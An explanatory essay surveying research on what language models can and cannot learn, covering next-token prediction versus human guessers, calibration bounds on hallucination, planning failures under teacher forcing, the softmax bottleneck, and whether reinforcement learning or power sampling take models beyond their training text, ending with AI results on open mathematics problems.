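If language models imitate people, then people would seem to set the standard in training, and a model could at best equal them. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, using a modern version of Shannon's guessing game. Sixty people made 18,530 guesses at the next token in passages from the web, seeing the correct token after each guess.

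People guessed right 29% of the time on average, and GPT-3 56% of the time. The smallest model, with 125 million parameters, was more accurate than every player. Practice made little difference. The seven players who made more than 500 guesses each, which took around five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

Some of the gap arose because people aren't used to thinking in tokens, and it shrank considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words. Training doesn't quite reward accuracy, so they ran a second test in which 54 people judged how likely one token was compared with another. People again did worse than small models, but this result is less certain because people are bad at expressing exact probabilities and some participants found the scoring confusing.

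These models were already better than people at predicting text, the task they were trained on, but much worse at writing an essay, so predicting and writing must be different skills. A writer needs to find one good way to continue, while a predictor has to give a suitable probability to every continuation that some author might have chosen, which requires knowing many subjects, styles and habits of punctuation.

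A language model learns to imitate people by predicting what they wrote, often after research, calculation or several drafts, rather than what a person would guess after reading the first half. To predict the results section of a scientific paper perfectly, a model would have to anticipate the outcome of the experiment, which the researchers themselves could not do beforehand. No model comes close to that, and the example shows only that the training objective continues to reward improvement beyond human level.

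### Facts that appear once

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match real frequencies on average. Kalai and Vempala proved that text sampled from a calibrated model must include false statements about some kinds of facts, even if the training data contain no errors.

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala apply the same idea to statements. Statements that a calibrated model produces with a given probability must occur in real text with that probability on average.

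Their theorem covers arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. One of their examples is a post about who ate a tuna sandwich for lunch, where, on which day and why. Suppose half of the lunch reports in the training data appear exactly once. A method that goes back to Alan Turing treats the share of items seen once as a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. So about half of future lunch reports will be new to the model.

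A calibrated model must then give about half of its probability to unseen lunch reports. It has no way to tell the true ones from the false ones, and there are vastly more possible lunches than actual ones. Nearly all the unseen lunches it describes will therefore be false. In its simplest form, the bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

false statements ≥ share seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n,

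where n is the number of training documents. With 100 million documents, half of the reports seen once and a million possible falsehoods for every fact, a perfectly calibrated model makes false statements at least 49.9% of the time.

The bound is weaker when there are fewer ways to be wrong. A birthday has only 364 wrong dates, so the third term alone is 300/364, or 0.82, and the bound is uninformative. *Innovation* (2026) describes a similar problem in a version of the theorem with weaker assumptions. That version becomes uninformative once the corpus is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements.

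In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this result that applies to birthdays and covers prompts and "I don't know" answers. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. For a perfectly calibrated model with a billion training examples, the correction terms in their theorem lower this minimum to about 19%.

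They derive the result from a more general link between writing statements and judging whether they are valid. Suppose a model's probabilities are used to sort statements into valid and invalid ones. The model's error rate in writing is then at least about twice its error rate in sorting, minus some correction terms. Their simplest example is a trigram model, which sees only the last two words. After both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", it sees only "out of". It must therefore give "her mind" the same probability in both cases, and likewise "his mind", so it is wrong at least half the time across the two prompts. This limit comes from the model's architecture and doesn't apply to a network that can see the whole sentence.

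### What the bound allows

The bound on arbitrary facts comes from the training objective, which tends to produce calibration. A miscalibrated model could lower its average surprisal by scaling the probabilities of some group of statements up or down, so its training has not yet reached a minimum. The proof does not depend on the network's design or on predicting one token at a time, so the theorem would also apply to a system that produced whole documents at once.

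Greedy decoding does little to prevent errors when a model lacks the relevant information. If it has no information about someone's birthday, any date it gives has a 364 in 365 chance of being wrong, whether it samples the date or chooses the top-ranked one. It can avoid the error only by declining to answer.

The theorem gives no reason to expect errors in other kinds of statements. A model can learn the rule behind "572 is less than 120,523", and most published books are mentioned many times in a large corpus. Kalai and Vempala therefore see no statistical reason why models must invent book titles, although models have often done so.

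Post-training can also make a model less calibrated and more truthful. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial system that never makes a false statement. It looks up answers in a database, uses a calculator for sums, and otherwise replies "I don't know". They conclude that false statements are inevitable only for base models.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes the persistence of false statements in chat models mainly to how developers test them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 30% sure of a birthday would score 0.3 points on average by guessing and none by saying "I don't know", so guessing is always the better strategy. If tests deducted one point for a wrong answer, guessing would lose 0.4 points on average. Of ten popular tests the paper examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and one gave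 partial credit.

Models from 2025 still made such errors. In May of that year, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. ChatGPT, DeepSeek-R1 and a Llama 4 model each gave a wrong title for Kalai's dissertation. None of them searched the web, which would probably have produced the right title. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (July 2026) still described false statements as a problem in even the most advanced language models.

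### Validity and breadth

A separate line of theory, known as language generation in the limit, concerns whether a system can avoid errors without becoming narrow. Here, a "language" is any set of valid texts. The system sees more and more examples from an unknown language and has to produce new texts that belong to it. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) examines the tension between producing only valid texts and achieving breadth, its term for covering the language's full range.

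Suppose, for example, that the valid texts are numbers. Either every whole number is valid, or every whole number is valid up to some unknown limit and only even numbers are valid above it. The largest number the system has seen is 100. If it writes 101, it may be wrong, because the limit could be 100. If it writes only even numbers above 100, it will never be wrong, but it will miss every odd number above 100 if all whole numbers are valid. More examples do not resolve this, because once they reach 1,000, the limit could be 1,000.

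Kalai and colleagues summarise the general result as showing that, for broad classes of languages, any system that goes beyond its training examples will either produce invalid texts or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

The loss of breadth need not be severe, however. In *Density Measures for Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2025) measured the share of a language that a system covers in the long run. In the example, a system that wrote only even numbers would cover half. Earlier methods could end up with a share of zero, but Kleinberg and Wei found one that always covers a share above zero and still makes no errors after some point.

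*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* allows a system to keep making errors at a fixed rate. It proves that for every combination of error rate and breadth, some collection of languages allows that combination but no stricter one. Researchers don't yet know exactly when a system can gain breadth by accepting more errors. Most of this theory also ignores how much computation a system would need, so it describes what a system could learn from examples in principle, not what a particular network will learn.

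This limit does not depend on next-token prediction, since it would also apply to a person who learned only from valid examples and was never told about a mistake. A system that could check each number before writing it would have no difficulty in the example, and many tasks in mathematics and programming allow such checks.

It is hard to tell whether current models are close to this limit, because it concerns what happens as the number of examples keeps growing, and nobody has a complete list of valid English texts. Chat models do show both faults, false statements and narrow answers. But much of the narrowness appears during post-training, so it would be a mistake to attribute it to the theorem.

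### Errors that accumulate

A common objection to producing text token by token is that small errors add up. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is about 87%. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) attributes versions of this argument to the computer scientist Yann LeCun and others.

The calculation is correct, but it assumes there is a single correct text and that an error can never be repaired. Neither is true of an essay, and a mathematician can notice a slip three lines later and go back. Bachmann and Nagarajan regard this as a problem with carrying out a plan during decoding. A program that checks the text and backtracks could fix it, as long as the model's individual predictions are good. They are more concerned about cases where training fails to produce good predictions at all.

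### A planning task that training fails to teach

They designed a simple route-finding task to show this. On a map, several separate roads lead out from a central point H. One runs through A and B to C, and another through D and E to F. The model gets the links in random order (E–F, A–B, H–D, B–C, H–A, D–E) and has to write the route from H to F, which is H, D, E, F. The only difficult step is choosing D over A. This is easy when working backwards from F, because only one link leads into each point.

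In ordinary training, the model always gets the correct preceding tokens as context, a practice called teacher forcing. When it has to predict E, it already has D and only needs to find the link that starts there. The same shortcut works for every later point. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's body language.

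Once a model has learned the shortcut, it can learn more only from the first choice. To get that choice right, the model must trace the whole path back from the goal, and a method with one faulty step is no better than guessing. If each of five steps had ten possible operations, only one of the 100,000 combinations would work, and nothing would indicate that a model was getting close.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained small transformers, the pretrained GPT-2 Large and a network of a different design called Mamba on 200,000 maps. All of them learned to reproduce the training routes, but on new maps of the same shape they were about 50% accurate with two roads and 20% with five, no better than picking a road at random. When the researchers put a model on a randomly chosen road, it nearly always followed that road to the end.

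The same networks could learn the task when they were trained differently. Even models trained from scratch learned it easily when the route was written backwards, from F to H. Hiding the correct route during training, so that the model had to predict every point from the map alone, also worked on some of the simpler maps. The architecture could therefore represent the solution, which suggests that the training objective caused the failure.

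Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the same thing happens with stories. Before writing a conflict, an author may have to invent the backstory that will later resolve it. A model that sees the conflict and backstory during training can learn to predict the resolution without learning how to plan it. They did not test this conjecture.

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, considers their broader claim unfounded, or at least very limited. Frydenlund confirmed that standard training fails even on a map with only nine points. But small changes, such as hiding or replacing some tokens in the correct route, made the task learnable with ordinary next-token training. These changes make the model practise following several links at once, so it can learn the difficult step in parts. Frydenlund's models still performed poorly as the maps grew, so the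 results refute the claim that next-token training can never teach the task but do not offer a practical way to learn large maps.

Later work has mostly treated the task as a test for new training objectives. Three examples are:

- *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) trained models to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they appear. On maps with five roads of length five, this was the only one of the objectives compared that reached perfect accuracy.
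- *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained a network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token, and solved close to 100% of the maps.
- Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, had models predict several tokens at once. This improved results on route-finding and on number and logic puzzles. For a simplified two-layer network, they also proved that this training leads it to start at the goal and work backwards.

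*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) calls the task a "minimal textbook adversarial example" for next-token learning. This seems fair. The failure is real, but the researchers had to construct a problem in which almost every token reveals the next one. The failure is also weak evidence about models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Such a model could first write the route backwards, which turns the task into the version that even small networks learned easily.

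### The bottleneck in the output layer

The softmax bottleneck limits the probabilities a network can represent. A language model condenses what it has computed about the context into a list of numbers, called the hidden state, then calculates a score for each token from that list. The list is usually much shorter than the vocabulary. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this limit with a toy model that has three tokens and a hidden state of one number.

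Suppose a model's only tokens are "mat", "floor" and "roof", and a hidden state h gives them scores of h, 0 and −h. If h is 1, softmax turns the scores into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If h is −1, "mat" and "roof" swap probabilities. They are equally probable only when h is 0, which makes "floor" equally probable too. The model therefore could never learn that a cat sits on mats and roofs but not on floors, or make "floor" more probable than both other tokens.

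Real models have hidden states with thousands of numbers, so they can represent far more distributions, but still not all of them. We can put the true probabilities in a table with a row for every token, a column for every context, and the logarithm of the token's probability in each cell. A model with d numbers in its hidden state can match this table exactly only if every column can be built by scaling and adding columns from one set of at most d + 1. The table for real language probably needs a larger set, in which case some of the model's probabilities must be wrong.

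Finlayson and colleagues used this to explain why truncated sampling works. Suppose a model never underestimates a token's probability by more than a tenth of its true value. The underestimates then add up to at most 0.1, so the model can't overestimate any token's probability by more than 0.1. Any token to which the model gives more than 0.1 must therefore be possible in real text, and a method that drops all other tokens will never write an impossible one. It will also drop many good tokens, so they proposed a method that uses the structure of the output layer to find good tokens with low probabilities. In a pilot study, the new method beat threshold methods when the settings were close to greedy decoding.

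A model can choose the right word despite the bottleneck. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) proved that with two numbers in the hidden state, a model can rank any token first in a vocabulary of any size and match its correct probability as closely as one likes. They argue that the bottleneck has a more serious effect on learning. During training, corrections for all the tokens must pass back through the same narrow layer to reach the rest of the network. In GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3, this layer removed 95% to 99% of the correction signal, measured by its size.

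To measure the effect, they trained eight models with two billion parameters that differed only in the width of this layer, from 32 to 4,096 numbers. The widest model reached the narrowest model's final loss with about one sixteenth as much training text. They also trained small networks on an artificial language in which every text repeats a single symbol. The networks learned this easily with a small vocabulary, but with 131,072 symbols they failed at every training speed tried, even though the architecture can represent the solution.

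This limit comes from the architecture, and current models still have it because nearly all of them use the same kind of output layer. In October 2026, *Copy-Paste Language Models* described it as a bottleneck on both what models can represent and how well they learn, and proposed adding a second path for predictions and corrections. But models with this layer clearly learn a great deal. The experiments show that the layer makes training less efficient, but they don't identify any kind of text that a large model cannot write.

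### When the right answer is an improbable text

Training on text can also affect tasks in which probability should be irrelevant. In *Embers of Autoregression* ("autoregression" is another name for next-token prediction), McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that models would be more accurate when the correct answer was probable text, even if the task had only one correct answer. They also expected higher accuracy on tasks that are common on the web and, to a lesser extent, on more probable inputs. The table shows some of their results for GPT-4.

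| Task | What differed | More probable or common | Less probable or rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a simple cipher | Correct answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Correct answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | Version of the task | 42% | 23% |
| Encode text in a simple cipher | Input | 21% | 11% |

A shift cipher moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is a well-known way to hide spoilers on the web. It is over 100 times more common there than a shift of 12, although the two are equally hard to decode. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. From a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet", which was fluent but almost entirely wrong.

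Arithmetic showed a similar pattern. GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply the same number by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of the correct 490.2.

These results give some support to the idea that language models favour probable text. When GPT-4 could not work out the answer reliably, its errors tended towards text that people might plausibly have written. McCoy and colleagues attribute this mainly to the training objective, and compare it to the back pain people get because their spines evolved in animals that walked on four legs. But the tendency is not a strict bound, since GPT-4 still reversed more than half of the improbable lists correctly.

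Training for reasoning weakened the effect. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests with o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. It did almost as well on rare versions of tasks as on common ones. For example, it formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%.

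The probability of the answer still affected o1-preview's accuracy on the cipher, which ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. The model also used more tokens to reason about improbable answers. When tasks were harder, it again did worse on rare tasks than on common ones. For instance, when all the words in a list began with "i", it was worse at sorting them into reverse alphabetical order than into alphabetical order.

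These tests date from September 2024, so they cannot show how strong the effect is in 2026 models. McCoy and colleagues suggest that one remedy would be to let a model use tools that don't involve probabilities, such as a computer program. A few lines of code can decode a shift of 12 as reliably as a shift of 13, whatever the message.

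## Can reinforcement learning and search take a model beyond its training text?

Some critics accept that language models write new sentences but argue that the models cannot go beyond what their training text contains. This could mean that some outputs are impossible for a model, or only that they are too improbable to appear in practice.

### Impossible and improbable texts

A distribution's support is the set of outputs with probability above zero. Softmax never gives a token a probability of zero, so a language model's support contains every text that fits within its maximum length, including proofs that nobody has found yet.

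This doesn't show much ability, because a program that picks tokens at random has the same support. With OLMo 2's vocabulary, such a program would write a given 100-token proof about once in 10⁵⁰⁰ attempts.

Top-k, nucleus (top-p) and min-p sampling can make some texts impossible by giving some low-ranked tokens a probability of zero. With a top-p of 0.7, for example, the model can never write that the cat sat on the roof, although it gives "roof" a probability of one in eight. This limit comes from the sampling settings, which whoever runs the model can change.

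The practical limit is the number of attempts an output needs. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is one in a million, a million attempts have about a 63% chance of producing at least one success, and three million have about a 95% chance. If p is instead one in a trillion, a million attempts have only about a one in a million chance.

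Here p is the total probability of all successful outputs, which can be far higher than the probability of any one of them. Any particular long proof has a tiny probability, but if nearly all the proofs the model might write are correct, p is still close to 1.

Repeated attempts also help only if there is a way to recognise a success. A program can run tests on computer code, and the proof checker Lean can verify every step of a proof written in its language. When successes are rare, a less reliable check can accept far more wrong answers than correct ones. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and one wrong answer in a thousand. If one attempt in a million is correct, a million attempts will produce, on average, one correct answer and about 1,000 wrong ones that pass the check.

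### What a reward can change

Reinforcement learning can make a rare success common. If training maximizes reward minus a KL penalty with weight β, the optimal distribution multiplies the odds of a correct answer against a wrong one by e raised to the difference in reward divided by β. With a reward of 1 for correct answers, 0 for wrong ones and a β of 1/14, the factor is e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million. The probability of a correct answer then rises from one in a million to about 55%.

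Actual training may never reach the ideal result the formula describes, because the model has to produce a correct answer before the training program can reward it. If each answer has a one-in-a-million chance of being correct and the program draws eight answers each time it uses a problem, a correct one will appear about once in 125,000 uses. Until then, every answer gets a reward of zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

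Training on easier problems can help a model solve harder ones. Suppose a solution requires 20 correct choices, and the model makes each one correctly half the time. It will solve the problem about once in a million attempts. If training on easier problems that involve only one or two of these choices teaches it to make each one correctly 95% of the time, it will solve the hard problem in about 36% of attempts, despite never having solved it during training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that ordering the training problems in a similar way can take a model beyond its base version.

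In this example, the model already had some chance of producing the solution, and training only made its existing choices more reliable. Someone could fairly call this sharpening an old ability. But one success in three attempts is far more useful than one in a million to anyone who wants the problem solved.

### Playing better than the people in the data

A model can outperform the people it learned from even without a reward. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained small networks to predict the next character in records of online games, without giving them the rules or the players' ratings. One network was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500.

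The first two networks played at a rating of about 1500 when sampled at a temperature of 0.001, which is nearly greedy decoding. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 1500 should score about 95% against one rated 1000.

Sampling at a low temperature acts like a majority vote. Suppose one player always finds the best move in the opening but picks at random from ten moves in the endgame, and another does the reverse. If half of all positions come from each stage, each player finds the best move 55% of the time. A network trained on both players' games gives the best move a probability of 0.55 in every position, and the other nine moves 0.05 each. It plays perfectly if it always takes the most probable move, but no better than the two players if it samples from these probabilities.

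Zhang and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, a model that samples at a temperature of 1 cannot beat its best teacher, because its average result is the average of its teachers' results. So in this case, choosing the most probable output takes the model beyond its sources. This works because the errors are individually rare and differ from one another, which is also why the mode had no misspellings in the example by Yoshida and colleagues.

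A majority vote cannot correct an error that most players make. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them, which Zhang and colleagues connect to a lack of diversity in its data. They claim only that models can remove their sources' errors in this way, not that models discover new strategies.

### The case that training only sharpens

Reinforcement learning might do little more than this kind of sharpening. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued for this view in a widely discussed paper, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models, mainly from the Qwen2.5 family, with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with checkable answers. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

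The trained models did better on a single attempt. But as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every mathematics test, even where a trained model had started nearly 30% ahead. On one test, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts.

The trained models' solutions also had high probabilities under the base models. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had made existing solutions easier to find without adding new ones, and that the base model sets an upper bound on the trained model's reasoning. But they found that a model could gain new reasoning patterns by learning from a stronger model's answers.

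*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a newer model, Qwen3-14B. Training raised pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points, but the number of problems solved within 64 attempts fell from 20 to 19. The test had only 30 problems, so a drop of one could easily be chance. Verma calls the result decisive for that training setup but not a universal theorem, and a planned longer run was cancelled because of it.

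In another experiment, Verma examined where training changes a model. The base model wrote 64-token continuations for 32 mathematics prompts, and Verma compared the probability of each token before and after training. The 10% of tokens at which the base model had been most uncertain accounted for about 70% of the total change. We would partly expect this, because a token that already has a probability of 0.999 has almost no room to rise. The result still fits the example with 20 choices, in which better decisions at a few uncertain points make a hopeless problem manageable.

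### What pass@k can and cannot show

A made-up test with two problems shows how the curves can cross. The base model solves the first problem in 20% of attempts and the second in 2%. Training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to 0.1%.

| Attempts (k) | Base model, average pass@k | Trained model, average pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 4 | 33% | 50% |
| 16 | 62% | 51% |
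| 256 | 99.7% | 61% |

The trained model is the better choice for someone who wants one answer, and the base model is better for someone with 256 attempts and a reliable checker. The crossing occurs because training moved probability from the second problem's solutions to the first's, not because the trained model can no longer solve the second problem. With 5,000 attempts, it would have a 99% chance of solving it.

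A high pass@k is good evidence that a base model can produce correct answers within k attempts. Failure is weaker evidence that the model can't solve a problem, because a solution might appear on the next attempt. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that an astronomical number of random token sequences would include a correct solution, but they point out that base models succeed within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is practical to run.

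Correct answers can also be lucky guesses. Answers in the American competition AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would give a pass@1024 of 64%. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. On a school mathematics test, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME, the base model had at least one for five of six problems, leaving out an ambiguous case, and the trained model for four of six. Luck doesn't seem to explain the base models' success, though these samples are small.

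Pass@k also assumes that someone can pick out the correct answer. This is realistic for programming problems with thorough tests, but less realistic for a mathematics problem whose answer nobody knows, unless the model also writes a proof that a program can check.

### Sharpening without training

If reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model's distribution, sharpening that distribution directly should work about as well. Karan and Du tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) by raising the probability of each complete text to the fourth power and sampling in proportion to the result. A text that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

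Lowering the temperature sharpens each next-token choice separately, rather than sharpening whole texts. In the earlier example with the texts "ab" (0.44), "ba" (0.28) and "bb" (0.28), lowering the temperature made the most probable text, "ab", rarer, while sharpening whole texts made it more common.

No program can calculate this for every possible long text, so Karan and Du used an approximation. Their program writes a block of text, picks a random point in everything written so far, and rewrites the text from there to the end of the block. It keeps the new version if the fourth power of its probability is higher than the old one's, after a correction for how often the program would propose each version. Otherwise, it sometimes keeps the new version, but less often the less probable that version is. It repeats this process ten times before adding the next block. On mathematics problems,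 the method generated almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

The table gives the share of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved in competition mathematics (MATH500), programming (HumanEval) and science (GPQA). The last row shows a version trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
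| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Sampling by powers of whole texts | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

The base model sharpened by power sampling came close to the model trained with reinforcement learning in mathematics and science, and beat it in programming, which the training had not covered. Its answers also stayed varied. With several attempts at each MATH500 problem, it did better than the trained model, and with many attempts it matched the unsharpened base model.

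Lowering the temperature, which requires no training, gave about two thirds of the improvement that reinforcement learning achieved on MATH500. Comparing a trained model with a base model at a temperature of 1 can therefore make the training look more important than it is.

The programming scores are weaker evidence than they appear. Reinforcement learning on mathematics lowered the programming score of another model, Phi-3.5-mini, from 21.3% to 13.4%, so beating the trained version of that model at programming is little evidence of what well-designed training could do.

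Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) found a faster method in *Scalable Power Sampling*. They proved that a program can sample from the same distribution one token at a time if it multiplies each token's low-temperature weight by a factor for how concentrated the probability of its continuations is. With squared probabilities in the example above, the weight of "a" is 0.44² × 1, because only "b" can follow it. The weight of "b" is 0.56² × 0.5, because its probability is split between two continuations. The program therefore chooses "a" 55% of the time, although "b" is the more probable next token.

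For real texts, the program estimates the factor by writing several trial continuations. This was more than ten times as fast as the rewriting method, and Ji and colleagues report that it matched or beat reinforcement learning in several tests.

### When a wrong answer is more probable

Sharpening cannot change how the answers rank by probability. If a wrong answer has a probability of 0.3 and the correct one 0.1, raising both to the fourth power makes the wrong answer 81 times as likely as the correct one, instead of 3 times. A reward can reverse the ranking because it depends on whether the answer is correct.

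Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, put this in a formula. Let α be the power, P the probability of a correct answer after sharpening, and δ the average log-probability of correct answers minus that of wrong ones, with both averages taken over the sharpened distribution. Then

dP/dα = P(1 − P)δ.

The terms P and 1 − P are never negative, so more sharpening helps when δ is positive and hurts when it is negative. As α grows without limit, the model always writes its most probable text, which helps only if that text is correct. In a test of five powers on 20 MATH500 problems, the best power ranged from 2 to 16 among the problems plotted. A fixed power of 4, which Karan and Du used, gave an average accuracy 17 percentage points lower than choosing the best power for each problem.

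Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, used the same training procedure to compare two rewards. A model earned a reward for correct answers to mathematics problems in one set of runs, and for writing text that had a high probability under its starting version, which is sharpening, in the other.

Training a three-billion-parameter Qwen model to write probable text raised its MATH500 score to 63.5% at first, but the score fell to 19.6% by the end of training. The same model reached 66.9% when trained for correct answers. The score fell because every extra token lowers a text's probability, so the model learned to write shorter and shorter answers. When Mittal and colleagues removed the advantage of stopping early, the final score was 60.0%.

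This is the same bias towards short texts that made empty translations the most probable ones. Mittal and colleagues conclude that sharpening during decoding works partly because the program lacks the computing power to do it thoroughly. Stahlberg and Byrne reached almost the same conclusion about beam search in 2019.

On harder competition problems, with a newer four-billion-parameter model, both beam search and the method from Karan and Du did worse than ordinary sampling. Training for correct answers did better than either. It also raised pass@k at the values of k tested, so the gain in reliability did not come only from a loss of variety. One possible explanation is that the most probable answer is wrong more often on hard problems, though Mittal and colleagues did not test this directly.

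These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that reinforcement learning only sharpens the model's existing probabilities. Sharpening can bring most of the benefit of reinforcement learning on easier problems, because the model already tends to give correct answers higher probability. On harder problems, the reward supplies information about correctness that the model's probabilities lack.

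### Training from an earlier starting point

The effect of reinforcement learning may also depend on the model's earlier training. For *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens and saved copies during training. They applied reinforcement learning to these copies, either directly or after supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions.

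After only four billion tokens of pretraining, applying reinforcement learning directly to the model raised its accuracy on school mathematics problems from about 2% to about 18%. Pass@32, the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts, also rose substantially. When reinforcement learning followed supervised fine-tuning on the same problems, pass@1 still rose but pass@32 fell slightly. Bansal and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had already taught the model how to solve these problems, and that reinforcement learning only refined those solutions.

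This explanation does not account for the results of Yue and colleagues, whose trained mathematics models also started directly from base models. The two studies may not conflict. Many of the crossings Yue and colleagues observed came at values of k above 32, the highest value Bansal and colleagues tested. The base models Yue and colleagues used had also finished pretraining and could already solve many of the problems, so reinforcement learning had less to add.

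Some training runs on the earliest copies did not improve the model, and direct reinforcement learning was less effective on harder competition problems. Adding ten billion tokens of text rich in mathematics and reasoning to pretraining increased the gain on those problems much more than making the model four times larger did. The pretraining text therefore still matters a great deal, even when later training uses none of it.

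The loss of pass@k may also come from the goal of the training. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers maximises only pass@1. The paper proposes maximising the logarithm of the success probability p, which equals

ln p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …].

Each term (1 − p)ᵏ is the probability that all k attempts fail, so this goal rewards at least one success in k attempts for every k, with less weight on larger k.

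The change gives more weight to hard problems. Under the ordinary goal, raising a success rate from 1% to 2% counts as much as raising it from 50% to 51%. Under the logarithmic goal, a small improvement at 1% counts 50 times as much as an equal one at 50%. The paper reports that models trained this way matched a standard method with as little as one twentieth of the attempts. A model must still solve a problem at least once to learn from it.

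### Open problems in mathematics

All these experiments used problems with known answers, some of which may have appeared in the training text. Open problems are a better test of whether a model can go beyond existing text, because nobody has written a solution for it to copy.

In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model found a counterexample to a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about the unit distance problem. The problem is to determine how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes the result as the first historically significant proof from an AI model, and calls it innovative because it drew on ideas from a distant area of mathematics. Human mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks.

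In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten more results. OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would cost about $2,000 at the price of one of its public models. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then translated each argument into Lean.

Specialists recognised these problems as important. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) describes spending a couple of years in graduate school on one of them. In *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he was most excited by a new lower bound on the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute the permanent of a matrix, a quantity similar to the determinant.

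These proofs show that a model can find solutions that people have not already written down. They are weaker evidence of how often it succeeds, because a list of successes leaves out the failures.

The October release gives a better idea of how often such results occur. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 resulting manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). If each group corresponds to one problem, the model made progress on about 9% of the problems. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026).

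If the model had needed a million attempts per problem, single attempts at 4,000 problems would have had only about a 0.4% chance of producing even one success. So for hundreds of these problems, a new result was a fairly likely output of the trained model, rather than a proof found by chance among a huge number of random texts.

The 9% figure is an average, however. If the model had a 9% chance on every problem, 50 attempts at each would solve about 99% of them. If it was almost certain to solve 9% of the problems and almost certain to fail on the rest, further attempts would add very little. The truth is probably somewhere between these two cases.

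A model can also do a lot of searching in response to a single prompt. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result. In that time, a model can try an approach, notice a mistake and start again. The idea that worked may have been improbable at the start, even if the whole process had a good chance of finding it.

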